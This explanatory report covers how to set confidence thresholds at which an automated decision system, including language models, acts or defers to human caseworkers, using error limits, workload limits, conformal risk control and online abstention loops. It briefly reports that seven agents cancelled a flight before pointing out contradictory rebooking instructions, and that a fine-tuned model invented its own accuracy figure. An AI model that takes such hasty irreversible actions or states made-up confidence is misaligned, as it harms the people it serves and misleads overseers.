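Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations of expected cost produced nearly perfect choices at six exchange rates from 2 to 50, including on film recommendations, which were not in its training data. But the model needed to be given its likely accuracy. Without that figure, it made one up and its score fell to about 84%. At a rate of 4, where the exact figure mattered most, it scored between 48% and 68%. The fine-tuned model could therefore apply a separate rate to each kind of claim, provided the office supplied the rates and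 reliable confidence levels.

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for caution. Seven models, with their reasoning modes switched off, could answer each of 2,291 questions themselves or take a score penalty to use an expert's answer. At the highest penalty, even a correct expert answer scored less than the model's own wrong answer. All seven models still asked for help, between 21% and 94% of the time. In a wider test of 46 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, 16 asked for help on more than half of the questions when doing so guaranteed a loss.

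Wording alone changed the models' choices. Five of the seven models asked for help more often, by up to 23 percentage points, when the prompt added that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, at no cost. An analyst who compared two prompts with different wording could easily mistake the effect of the wording for a response to different stakes.

You et al. also found that fine-tuning reduced the points lost through bad choices by 59% to 87% but made choices less consistent between situations with the same expected score. A separate program that compared the expected scores and chose the source of the answer gained 0.18 to 0.27 points per question over the models' own choices. This favours keeping the threshold outside the model, where the office can inspect it and change it for each kind of claim.

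Other tests examine whether AI agents are more careful when an action changes something. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair have a single difference, such as a missing detail or conflicting records, so the agent should carry out one and either refuse the other or ask for clarification. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

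About half of the pairs asked the agent to change something, such as by sending an email or deleting a file, and the others asked only for information. A higher threshold for actions that change things should have produced more refusals in the first group. The models refused or asked for clarification at almost the same rate in both groups, 63% and 62%. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

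This is indirect evidence about thresholds, since a model that goes ahead may not have noticed the problem. But in tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of failures came after the agent had received the relevant information. The comparison also counts any change as an action, even one that is easy to undo.

Newer models still differ widely. *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used 60 pairs of possible and impossible tasks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those of Liu and colleagues. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra handled both tasks correctly in 70% of pairs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so in 38%.

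Luo and colleagues also told GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, when to abstain. The share of impossible tasks on which it correctly abstained rose from 62% to 68%, but the share of possible tasks it completed fell from 68% to 63%. Raising the threshold for every task would have much the same effect. When they instead revised the prompts, tools and checks around the model, it correctly abstained on 83% of the impossible tasks and completed 77% of the possible ones. The revisions included checks for conflicting evidence and for permission before important actions, which helped the agent distinguish the two kinds of task.

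### How many answers separate thresholds need

Each threshold needs its own evidence. In the earlier example, locating one threshold to within 0.05 with 95% probability took 74 decisions, so six kinds of claim would take 444. Even then, the chance that all six estimates are within 0.05 is about 74% if their errors are independent. To be 95% sure of all six, the analyst can divide the permitted chance of failure, δ, by six. The formula then gives 110 decisions for each kind of claim, or 660 in total.

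Rare cases are the hardest to learn about, and they are often the most serious. If only 2% of claims could lead to an eviction, the office would need to process about 3,700 claims to get 74 decisions on eviction cases. Choosing which cases to ask about would speed this up, but the office would still have to question people about each kind of case separately.

Each added factor also multiplies the number of contexts. Three levels of stakes, four groups with different calibration and two levels of workload make 24 combinations, which would need 1,776 decisions. The office can avoid most of this work by handling each factor separately. Recalibrating the four groups lets them share thresholds, which leaves six combinations. If a backlog doubles the cost of every review, the office can halve each exchange rate instead of learning new thresholds. It then has only three thresholds to learn, which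 takes 222 decisions.

Recalibration needs fewer checked cases, and nobody has to judge how bad an error is. Khan and Misri's simplest correction worked almost as well with 10 labelled questions per group as with 320. A more flexible method needed about 40 per group to do better. The checks must be careful, because habitual approvals would make the system look more accurate than it is.

### Pooling answers and ordering thresholds

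The office can also use answers about one kind of claim to improve its estimate for another. Simoiu and colleagues do this in their analysis of 4.5 million traffic stops by 100 police departments. Their model estimates thresholds for all the departments together. Where a department has little data on a group of drivers, the model moves the estimate towards the statewide average.

A simple version takes a weighted average of a context's own estimate and the average across contexts. The weight on the context's own estimate is

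w = s²/(s² + e²)

where s is the typical difference between the true thresholds and their average, and e is the typical error of the estimate. Suppose the average threshold is 0.90, s is 0.03 and e is 0.06. The weight is then 0.2. If a few answers about a new kind of grant suggest a threshold of 0.80, pooling raises the estimate to 0.88.

Pooling can greatly reduce the data needed when contexts are similar. *Hierarchical Bayesian estimation of motor-evoked potential recruitment curves* (2024) uses it to estimate the stimulus strength at which a muscle starts to respond. The pooled model needed fewer participants than separate estimates to detect a change in this threshold, and its false alarm rate stayed well below 5%.

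Pooling is risky because it changes the estimates most where data are scarce, and the office may have good reason to treat those cases differently. If the few answers about evictions suggest a threshold of 0.98, the same calculation reduces it to about 0.92. The implied rate falls from 50 deferrals per error to about 12, only because evictions are rare. Pooling also assigns an exchange rate for evictions to an official who has none, based on decisions about heating grants. The office should therefore pool only among claims with similar stakes.

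The office can instead use an ordering constraint to link the thresholds for claims with different stakes. For example, it might require that the threshold for irreversible decisions is never lower than the one for reversible decisions. An official can set this constraint by judging only which errors are worse, without any exchange rate between errors and deferrals.

An ordering constraint also makes each answer more informative. If an official defers reversible decisions at 0.80, the office can infer that irreversible ones at 0.80 should go to a caseworker too. If the official lets the system make irreversible decisions at 0.97, the system can also make reversible ones at that level. When estimated thresholds violate the constraint, a standard method replaces them with their average, weighted by the number of answers behind each. Suppose the threshold for reversible decisions is estimated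 at 0.90 from 80 answers, and the threshold for irreversible ones at 0.85 from 20 answers. Both become 0.89.

The constraint isn't always justified, because a threshold depends on the cost of deferral as well as the cost of error. If an irreversible error is twice as bad but a review takes three times as much work, a rate of 8 falls to 5.3 and the threshold drops from 0.875 to 0.81. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, as when a family needs an emergency payment before the weekend. The office should impose the constraint only if deferring irreversible decisions costs no more than deferring reversible ones, reviewers are at least as reliable on them, and the confidence levels are calibrated in both groups.

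The office should therefore investigate a violation before averaging it out. If an official lets the system make irreversible decisions at 0.85 but defers reversible ones at 0.90, the office should check the calibration of both groups, repeat the questions in a different order, and ask the official how a delay would affect the claimant.

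## Setting a limit on errors or on workload instead of a price

The methods so far either need an exchange rate, R, or infer one from people's answers. An official who has no rate may still be able to state a limit, such as that no more than 4% of the system's decisions may be wrong, or that caseworkers can take no more than 200 claims a month. Either limit is enough to set a threshold without anyone having to say how many deferrals are as bad as one error.

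### Two models with a limit

*Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis* (Pietraszek, 2005) defined both kinds of limit for systems that choose between two answers. In its simulations, the cost assigned to an abstention strongly affected how many cases the system left undecided, and in many fields somebody would have to estimate that cost.

In the bounded-improvement model, the office sets the highest selective risk it will accept, λ, and looks for the greatest coverage:

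maximise coverage, subject to selective risk ≤ λ

In the bounded-coverage model, it sets the lowest coverage it will accept, ω, and looks for the lowest selective risk:

minimise selective risk, subject to coverage ≥ ω

Pietraszek calls the second model bounded abstention, since a coverage of at least 80% means abstaining on at most 20% of cases. The reviewers' speed can set the limit. If cases arrive at a rate c and people can process them at a rate m, the system can abstain on at most m/c of them. Suppose the benefits office receives 1,000 claims a month and caseworkers have 67 hours for reviews that take 20 minutes each. They can review about 200 claims, so ω is 80%.

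Franc and colleagues recommend these models for cases where errors and rejections have costs in different physical units. Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, consider a similar situation, where nobody can put a precise cost on abstention but there is a limit to how fast reviewers can work. If wrongly refusing a claim is worse than wrongly paying one, Pietraszek's versions still need the ratio of those two costs.

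### Why both limits lead to a threshold

Franc and colleagues prove that the best rule has the same form in the cost-based model and the two models with limits. The system acts if the expected error on a case is below a cut-off and defers if it is above. At the cut-off, it may have to choose between acting and deferring at random.

Under either limit, the best policy acts on claims in order of confidence, starting with the highest, and the limit only determines where it stops. Suppose a policy instead acts on a claim at confidence 0.80 and defers one at 0.97. Swapping the two decisions keeps coverage the same and lowers the expected number of errors by 0.17. The original policy therefore can't be the best one under a workload limit, and under an error limit the swap makes room to act on more claims.

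With a workload limit, the stopping point is easy to find by counting. An error limit is harder to apply, because each additional case the system acts on changes both the expected number of errors and the number of decisions. Franc and Prusa (2019), in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, simplify the problem by subtracting the error limit, λ, from each case's chance of error. The selective risk, which is the error rate on the cases the system acts on, stays within the limit as long as these differences add up to zero or less over those cases.

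With a limit of 4%, each claim at 0.99 has a 1% chance of error and so adds 0.03 to an allowance for riskier claims. The 400 claims at 0.99 add 12 and the 200 at 0.97 add 2, for a total of 14. Each claim at 0.90 uses 0.06, so all 200 use 12. Each claim at 0.80 uses 0.16, so the remaining 2 are enough for 12.5 of the 100 claims at that level. The system should therefore act on each of those 100 claims with probability 1/8.

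Franc and Prusa write the cut-off on expected error as λ + b, where λ is the error limit and b is the amount by which the last cases may exceed it. Here λ is 0.04 and b is 0.16, so the cut-off is 0.20 and the confidence threshold is 0.80. A 4% limit therefore lets the system decide some claims that it has a 20% chance of getting wrong.

Franc and Prusa point out that with continuous confidence levels, hardly any cases lie exactly at the cut-off, so the random choice has a negligible effect. But the office has only five levels, and it may not want to tell a claimant that a lottery decided who got a caseworker. If it treats all claims at the same level alike, it acts on the 800 claims at 0.90 or above, and its coverage is slightly lower.

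Both models also work with less informative confidence scores than the cost-ratio rule requires. Franc and colleagues show that the scores only have to rank cases correctly by their chance of error. If a system reports 0.95 when it should report 0.90, and 0.90 when it should report 0.80, the office can still find the right cut-off by checking a sample of claims. If it applied the cost-ratio rule to the reported scores, it would act on too many claims.

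### The exchange rate implied by a limit

In the first month, the 4% error limit and the 200-deferral limit give the same policy if the office doesn't split groups. The system acts on 800 claims, as it would at any exchange rate between 5 and 10, so both limits imply a rate in that range.

Now suppose a month with harder claims, 200 at each of the five confidence levels. Neither the system's calibration nor anyone's opinion of errors and deferrals has changed.

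| Lowest confidence acted on | First month: claims acted on | Errors | Selective risk | Harder month: claims acted on | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 4 | 1.0% | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| 0.97 | 600 | 10 | 1.7% | 400 | 8 | 2.0% |
| 0.90 | 800 | 30 | 3.75% | 600 | 28 | 4.7% |
| 0.80 | 900 | 50 | 5.6% | 800 | 68 | 8.5% |
| 0.60 | 1,000 | 90 | 9.0% | 1,000 | 148 | 14.8% |

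The two limits now lead to very different policies, and a fixed rate of 8 leads to a third.

| Rule in the harder month | Claims acted on | Errors | Deferrals | Implied R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk of at most 4% | 400 | 8 | 600 | 10 to 33 |
| Fixed exchange rate of 8 | 600 | 28 | 400 | 8 |
| At most 200 deferrals | 800 | 68 | 200 | 2.5 to 5 |

In the difficult month, the error limit triples caseworkers' reviews, while the workload limit exposes claimants to more than twice as many errors. With a fixed rate, deferrals double and errors stay about the same. Franc and Prusa's formula explains why the rates change under the limits. The implied R is 1/(λ + b), and the office chooses λ, but b depends on the mix of claims.

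Applying an error limit separately to each month can also waste reviews. If the office splits groups to use its full 4%, it acts on about 12 claims at 0.80 in the first month and defers about 67 claims at 0.90 in the second. Deferring those 12 and acting on 12 more of the claims at 0.90 would prevent about one error with the same number of deferrals. A yearly limit would allow this swap, but claimants in a hard month would face a higher error rate.

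### Whether a limit needs a price behind it

One could object that a limit still implies an exchange rate between errors and deferrals, but one that nobody has examined. In the harder month, accepting the 200-deferral limit saves 200 reviews on the claims at 0.80 and lets 40 errors through, which makes sense only if an error is no worse than 5 deferrals. An official who has settled on a rate of 8 deferrals per error should reject that policy and use the rate instead of either limit.

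The objection is weaker for an official who has no rate. As with the choice between policies A and B, an implied rate doesn't show that anybody weighed errors against deferrals, because the limit may have another basis.

Staffing is the clearest example. If the office has 67 hours for reviews and can't get more this month, the 200-deferral limit reflects how much time caseworkers have, not how bad the office thinks errors are. An official with a rate of 50 would face the same limit. This defence is weaker once the office can hire. Another 67 hours in the harder month would prevent 40 errors, or one for every 100 minutes of work, and somebody has to decide whether that is worth paying for.

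The law may also set the limit. If a statute capped wrong automated decisions at 4%, the official could comply without any view about R. Legislators might have chosen the figure by weighing errors against reviews, or they might have copied it from another statute.

A duty to claimants supports an error limit less well than it seems to, because a limit on selective risk protects claimants on average, and each claimant's protection depends on who else applies. If another 400 claims at 0.99 arrived in the first month, they would add 12 to the allowance. The system could then decide 75 more of the claims at 0.80, and those claimants would lose their caseworker because other people had submitted easy claims.

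If the office has a duty to each claimant, a limit on each claimant's risk fits better. A maximum 12.5% chance of a wrong automated decision, for example, sets the threshold at 0.875 every month. An exchange rate of 8 would give the same threshold, but this limit doesn't depend on how burdensome a review is. However, the rule doesn't limit the number of deferrals, and an official who would abandon it if it required 900 reviews a month is giving some weight to workload.

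An official can set a limit without naming a rate, but claimants and caseworkers still face the trade-off. Working out the implied rate each month is therefore a sensible check. In the harder month, the implied ranges of 2.5 to 5 and 10 to 33 both still overlap with the rates from 4 to 20 that the official finds defensible. If the workload limit's rate fell below 4 in a later month, the official would have a reason to reconsider the limit, even without knowing the right rate.

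### Guaranteeing a limit from a finite sample

The policies above rely on known error rates. The office has to estimate these from past claims that caseworkers have checked, and a threshold that meets an error limit in that sample may exceed it on later claims. A workload limit is easier to set because the office can count how many claims fall below a threshold without knowing which decisions were right. Shekhar and colleagues likewise use unchecked cases to find where their system abstains.

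With a limit on the average share of deferrals, the number still varies from month to month. If every claim has a 20% chance of falling below the threshold, the number of deferrals among 1,000 claims will typically be within about 13 of 200, and nearly half of all months will exceed 200. To stay within 200, the office could aim for an average of 175 a month, or collect the whole month's claims and defer the 200 with the lowest confidence.

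For errors, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, add a small safety margin to the sample's error rate. The method needs a loss for each case that has a known maximum and never rises when the system becomes more cautious. The office can set the loss at 1 if the system would act on a claim and get it wrong, and at 0 otherwise. It then follows these steps:

1. Check n past claims and count the errors that the system would have made at each possible threshold.
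2. For each threshold, calculate (errors + 1)/(n + 1).
3. Use the lowest threshold at which the result is no higher than the limit. If there is none, defer everything.

The extra 1 counts the next claim as an error. The method assumes that the checked claims and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The next claim is then equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so a threshold that keeps their average loss within the limit also keeps the expected loss on the next claim within it.

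Suppose errors are limited to 3% of all claims received, and the office checks 1,000 claims and finds exactly the errors in the first month's table. Acting at 0.90 or above gives 31/1,001, or 3.1%, which is too high. Acting at 0.97 or above gives 11/1,001, or 1.1%, so the system acts on only 600 claims. With one fewer error at 0.90, it could have acted on 800. If the office checks 32 or fewer claims, even finding no errors isn't enough to meet the limit, because 1/33 is more than 3%.

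This limit applies to errors per claim received rather than selective risk, which doesn't suit the method because raising the threshold can remove correct decisions from the average and push it up. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the loss can rise with caution, the true risk can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the approach to such losses. One of its results bounds the average error of corrected predictions within each group, but the bound is looser for rarer groups, so it would give the weakest protection to the few claimants facing eviction.

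The guarantee is also an average over both the checked sample and the next case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, so an office with an unlucky sample can exceed the limit for as long as it uses the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, with a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, they missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

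An office that wants its own threshold to be safe can use a method with a stronger guarantee, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*. The office chooses a permitted chance of failure, δ, often 10%. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every threshold that the method approves has a true risk within the limit. The risk doesn't have to fall as the threshold rises, so the method can handle selective risk directly. It works as follows:

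1. List the possible thresholds before looking at the checked claims.
2. For each one, start from the hypothesis that its risk is above the limit.
3. Calculate a p-value, which is small if the sample would be surprisingly good under that hypothesis.
4. Approve the thresholds that pass a test designed to keep the chance of even one false approval below δ.

The last step matters because each test is another opportunity to approve a bad threshold by chance. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the formula for the probability of at least one false approval when the tests are independent and every threshold breaks the limit. With 20 thresholds tested at 10% each, that probability is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Dividing δ by the number of tests solves this but makes each test harder to pass. The office can avoid the division by testing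 from the most cautious threshold downwards and stopping at the first failure.

The p-value formula makes a large difference. The simplest one, which *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) includes in its algorithm, is e^(−2m(λ − r)²), where m is the number of checked claims on which the system acts and r is the share it gets wrong. *Learn then Test* uses a sharper formula that takes account of how rare errors are. With the same 1,000 checked claims and a 4% limit on selective risk, they give these results:

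| Lowest confidence acted on | Claims acted on | Errors | Simple p-value | Sharper p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.001 |
| 0.97 | 600 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.002 |
| 0.90 | 800 | 30 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

At a δ of 10%, no threshold passes under the simple formula. The first two pass under the sharper one, so the system acts on 600 claims. Acting on 800 would stay within the limit if the true error rate were 3.75%, but the sample is too small to rule out a rate slightly above 4%. Ruling that out would take roughly 25,000 checked claims with the same 3.75% error rate, and each careful check takes as much of a caseworker's time as a deferral. Deciding how much certainty to require is therefore another trade-off between errors and staff time.

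Testing from the top can also fail for lack of data. With a 4% limit, if only 50 checked claims had a confidence of 0.99 and all were right, the p-value would be 0.13 and the test would stop there, even if the next threshold had hundreds of claims and would have passed. The first threshold needs at least 57 claims without an error to pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting at several points and dividing δ among them.

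Neither guarantee holds if the kind of claims that arrive changes. *Learn then Test* assumes that cases are independent draws from one fixed source, which is stricter than exchangeability. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to improve valid methods for controlling an expected loss, but still assumes exchangeability. The harder month violates both assumptions. At a threshold of 0.90, the selective risk rises from 3.75% to 4.7%, even though every confidence level is as accurate as before. The office would have to check new claims or adjust the threshold during use as verdicts come in.

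### Trade-off curves and undominated thresholds

An official can look at all the available combinations of selective risk and coverage before choosing a limit. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold, and each half of the two-month table gives one such curve. Every point on a risk-coverage curve solves the bounded-coverage model for some ω.

The curve shows how many errors each further deferral prevents. In the first month, the first 100 deferrals prevent 40 errors and the last 400 prevent only 4. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, also find diminishing returns in simulations with 10,000 cases. They suggest varying the review budget to show managers the best performance at each staffing level.

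The usefulness of such a curve depends on how it measures performance. Muric and Minton's main formula counts correct positive decisions, including those a reviewer makes, and subtracts nothing for false positives. Accepting every case automatically would therefore maximise the count without any review. Counting all correct decisions, which they mention as an alternative, avoids this problem.

Researchers often compare systems by the area under the curve. Franc and colleagues show that this area estimates the average selective risk if coverage were chosen uniformly at random. An office that can review only 20% of its claims should compare systems at 80% coverage, because a system with a smaller area may still be worse there.

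When there are two kinds of error, the possible policies no longer lie on a single curve. *MOBA* (Guan, 2019) therefore minimises the false positive rate and the false negative rate as separate objectives, with a cap on abstentions for each class of case. The system abstains between two thresholds. An evolutionary algorithm starts with 20 random pairs of thresholds, then combines and alters the best of them over 100 generations. It returns 20 undominated pairs, meaning that it found no other pair that lowers one error rate without raising the other.

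Guan leaves the choice among the 20 pairs to the user. If the costs are known, the user picks the pair with the lowest expected cost, and can pick again without new training if the costs change. If they aren't known, the user can set maximum abstention rates and take the pair within those limits that scores best on some measure, such as the average of the two rates of correct decisions.

That last step reintroduces an exchange rate between the two errors. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claimants are entitled to support and 100 are not. One percentage point on the wrongful refusal rate is then 9 people, while one point on the wrongful payment rate is 1 person. Ranking policies by the average of the two rates therefore counts one wrongful payment as heavily as nine wrongful refusals, a weighting few offices would say they agree with.

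Guan compared MOBA with a cost-based model on nine data sets, using 1,000 random sets of costs at a time. On diabetes data, under one cost scheme, MOBA had a lower cost than the other model in 459 of the 1,000, a higher cost in 443 and the same cost in the rest. On radar data, its cost was lower in 744 and higher in 158. But Guan took the caps on abstention from the cost-based model's results, so the comparison doesn't show how well MOBA performs when someone has to set the caps without knowing any costs.

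Listing undominated options doesn't narrow the benefits office's choice of threshold. Each of its five thresholds has either fewer errors or fewer deferrals than any other, so none dominates another. The only policies that are ruled out are those that defer some claims while acting on lower-scoring ones, such as deferring at 0.97 while acting at 0.80.

### Setting both limits at once

If an office limits both errors and workload but sets the limits loosely, it still has to choose among the policies that meet them. In the first month, limits of 6% selective risk and 400 deferrals would allow both policy A and policy B, which the official couldn't rank.

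*Learn then Test* can check several limits together by approving only settings that meet all of them. In *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example from the MAPIE software library for these methods, a simulated language model judges whether answers contain claims that their source doesn't support. The model must be right at least 80% of the time when it flags an answer and at least 85% when it clears one, and it may abstain on at most 20% of answers. Three pairs of thresholds passed at 90% confidence, and the best pair abstained on 7.7% of new answers.

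A naive choice, based only on the sample's figures, abstained on no answers. It was right on 81.6% of the new answers it flagged and 92.3% of those it cleared, so it also met all three limits. The guarantee provided by the extra abstentions turned out not to be needed in this example, though the naive choice had a margin of less than two percentage points.

If the limits are too tight, no threshold meets both. In the harder month, staying within 200 deferrals means a selective risk of 8.5%, while a 4% risk limit requires at least 467 deferrals, or 600 if the office treats groups as a whole. An error limit alone can also be impossible to meet. Even if the system acts only on claims at 0.99, its selective risk is 1%, so a limit of 0.5% would force it to defer every claim.

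Abstaining more often usually lowers the error rate, but reaching a target can require abstaining on a large share of cases. Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava (2024) prove in *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* that, with the best possible rule, the error rate never rises as the share of abstentions grows. They emphasise that a few abstentions are often enough. But in their opening example, the best classifier errs on 15.9% of cases, and reaching a 5% target requires abstaining on about 43%.

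When *Learn then Test* can't meet a limit, it returns no threshold and leaves the user to decide what to do. Conformal risk control instead uses the most cautious setting, which in the benefits office would send all 1,000 claims to caseworkers who have time for 200. The office should therefore decide beforehand which limit to relax if it can't meet both.

If the error limit takes priority in the harder month, the office needs 133 extra hours for reviews, or 400 claimants have to wait. If the workload limit takes priority, 68 claimants get a wrong decision. The office could also choose a policy between these two, with 28 errors and 400 deferrals. This would result in 20 more errors than the error limit's policy but save 200 reviews. Moving from there to the workload limit's policy would add another 40 errors and save another 200 reviews. An official whose rate is between 5 and 10 reviews per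 error avoided would choose the middle policy. An official without a rate could choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across all the defensible rates, or ask for more staff.

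## Updating the threshold from approvals and rejections during use

A threshold that kept errors within a limit on last year's claims may let errors exceed that limit when harder claims arrive, so the office can adjust the threshold during use. The system acts or abstains on each claim based on its confidence level. If it acts, somebody may later accept or reject the result. The office raises the threshold after too many rejections and lowers it after a long run of approvals.

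The difficulty with this loop is that the threshold decides which claims produce any feedback at all.

### Two opposite gaps in the feedback

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cover only the decisions that the system made, so they can reveal wrong decisions but not needless deferrals. Needless deferrals show up only in reviews of the claims that the system left to a caseworker. *Online Decision Mediation* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2022) calls this "abstentive feedback", and it doesn't cover the decisions that the system made itself.

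| Feedback | If the threshold is too low | If the threshold is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the system's decisions | Rejections pile up | Nothing shows it |
| Reviews of deferred claims | Nothing shows it | Caseworkers keep reaching the system's answer |

Both are forms of partial feedback. The best-known form is bandit feedback, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler who picks one of several machines learns what it pays, but not what the others would have paid.

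Apple tasting, an older problem introduced by Helmbold and colleagues in 2000, is closer to the benefits office. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) describes a customer at a fruit stall who learns whether an apple is good only by eating it. Eating corresponds to acting, and a bad apple to an error. In *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021), the taster works for the seller and wants to taste only the bad apples, because a tasted apple can't be sold. Tasting then corresponds to a caseworker's review, which is wasted on a claim that the system would have got right.

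### How a threshold gets stuck

Suppose the office collects only ratings and lets the system act at a given confidence level as long as people have approved at least 87.5% of its decisions at that level, which matches an exchange rate of 8. The office first checks the approval rate after ten decisions.

At a confidence of 0.90, the system is right nine times in ten, so it should decide these claims. But there is a 26% chance that at least two of its first ten decisions are wrong, which would put the approval rate at 80% or less. If that happens, the office defers all claims at this level and gets no more ratings for them, so the approval rate never recovers. Caseworkers then review 200 claims a month that the system should decide.

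If the first ten decisions at 0.80 all happen to be right, by contrast, the system keeps acting, and later rejections correct the record. With ratings alone, chance therefore raises the threshold more often than it lowers it.

When the feedback comes from reviews of deferred claims, the threshold gets stuck too low instead. Jarrett and colleagues point out that a system that is wrongly confident about some kind of case never defers such cases to the expert, so it can repeat the mistake indefinitely.

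The remedy is to explore, sometimes making a choice that looks worse in order to learn from it. *Apple Tasting* (2023) counts a problem as learnable if the learner's extra mistakes, those beyond what the best fixed rule would make, approach zero as a share of all cases. Devale and colleagues report that in many such problems, the number of extra mistakes grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases. If it were exactly the square root, the learner would make 100 extra mistakes in 10,000 cases and 1,000 in a million, so the rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

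Devale and colleagues also show that learning can be much faster if the learner chooses the order of the cases. Suppose all apples redder than some unknown shade are good and all others are bad. A customer who starts with the reddest and works down eats only one bad apple before knowing where to stop. Claims have no such boundary, since the system is right on some at 0.60 and wrong on some at 0.99, so the office can't expect to learn with so few mistakes.

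### A loop that holds an error limit

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents ExAUL, a loop for language models that answer questions and receive a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The user sets a limit, α, on selective risk, and the loop searches for a threshold that keeps the risk within that limit.

ExAUL doesn't keep one current threshold. It keeps a weight for each of many possible thresholds, 1,000 in most of the experiments, and repeats four steps:

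1. Draw a threshold at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
2. Answer the question if the confidence score is at least as high as the threshold. Otherwise say "I don't know".
3. If the system answered, record whether the user accepted the answer.
4. Charge thresholds for the result, and reduce the weights of those with higher charges.

A correct answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs W, and an abstention costs 1 + αW. The user sets W, which controls how much errors matter relative to coverage. (The algorithm divides all charges by 1 + W to keep them between 0 and 1.)

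The random draw provides the exploration. Even when most of the weight is on high thresholds, the system sometimes draws a low one and answers a question it would normally decline.

ExAUL also learns from rounds without feedback. Suppose it draws a threshold of 0.95 and the next question has a score of 0.90. It abstains and gets no feedback. But every threshold above 0.90 would also have led it to abstain, so ExAUL penalizes all of them for an abstention. If it had drawn 0.85 and answered wrongly, every threshold up to 0.90 would have led to the same mistake, so ExAUL would penalize all of them for the error. Lee and colleagues call this feedback unlocking. It lets a single round update hundreds of thresholds, and the penalties for abstaining bring down a threshold that is stuck too high.

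The charges also have to allow for how rarely some results appear. If the thresholds up to 0.90 together have a 10% chance of being drawn, the loop misses nine in ten of the mistakes they would make. To compensate, it adds a small constant to the probability of observing each charge and divides the charge by that sum, so each mistake it observes in this example counts almost ten times. The constant stops rare events from causing huge jumps.

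### The guarantee on selective risk

The guarantee is based on regret, the amount by which the loop's total charge exceeds that of the best single threshold in hindsight. One available threshold abstains on everything. After T questions, its total charge is T(1 + αW). If the loop gave N answers and E of them were wrong, its own total is EW + (T − N)(1 + αW). The loop can't do worse than constant abstention by more than its regret. Writing G for the regret before the charges are scaled down, and rearranging, we get

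E − αN ≤ (N + G)/W

The left side is the number of errors beyond the limit. Lee and colleagues set W to the square root of T and prove that regret grows slowly enough that the excess shrinks towards zero as a share of all questions. The result doesn't require calibrated scores or a stable mix of questions. It holds even if an opponent picks each question after studying the loop's past behaviour, as long as the opponent can't see the current draw.

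However, the guarantee is weak for realistic numbers of claims. Suppose the benefits office chooses among six thresholds, one for each confidence level and one that defers everything, and the system acts on 80% of claims. The office would need about 1.2 million claims, a century's worth, for the formula to guarantee with 95% probability that selective risk is within one percentage point of the limit.

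The loop can also be more cautious than the limit requires. Its charges imply an exchange rate of

R = W/(1 + αW)

With 10,000 claims and a 4% limit, W is 100 and R is 20. The total charge is then lowest when the system defers the claims at 0.90 and acts on 600 claims a month, with a selective risk of 1.7%. Acting on 800 would also have met the limit, at 3.75%. Reducing W to 16 lowers R to 9.8, and the system acts on the 800. But under the formula, selective risk can then exceed the limit by 1/16, about six percentage points, however long the loop runs. An office that chooses W to get a good guarantee also sets an exchange rate, perhaps without noticing.

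### Results with language models

Experimental results were much better than the guarantee. In one test with a limit of 20%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, answered 30,000 questions that people had typed into a search engine.

| Method | Selective risk, GPT-5.4 | Selective risk, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Standard bandit algorithm, without unlocking | 24.6% | 34.4% |
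| ExAUL | 18.1% | 19.9% |
| Same approach, with every answer checked | 16.6% | 17.2% |

The standard algorithm learns about one threshold at a time and still hadn't reached the limit after 30,000 questions. ExAUL came close to the version that also received feedback on whether withheld answers were right.

In a simulated conversation, one model asked questions about a passage and changed the subject after at most ten turns. ExAUL's selective risk fell steadily to about 11% after 15,000 questions, just above the 10% limit, compared with about 19% for a system that never abstained. Lee and colleagues also had a model choose questions to trick the loop into answering wrongly or abstaining needlessly, and selective risk stayed below that test's 20% limit.

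The guarantee covers only the stream as a whole, and the results were worse for people with hard questions. When Lee and colleagues mixed an easy and a hard set of questions under a 10% limit, GPT-5.4's overall selective risk ranged from 7.0% when a fifth of the questions were hard to 13.8% when four fifths were. Across these mixtures, selective risk was about 5% to 7% on the easy questions and 16% to 21% on the hard ones.

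Poor confidence scores can also make the loop drift towards abstaining on everything. GPT-5.4's answers had the highest possible confidence score on 44.5% of the search questions, and 14.8% of those answers were wrong. No threshold can separate answers with the same score, so the drift occurs when the limit is well below 14.8%. The few answers the loop gives while exploring can then have a selective risk above the limit, although the number of excess errors stays small.

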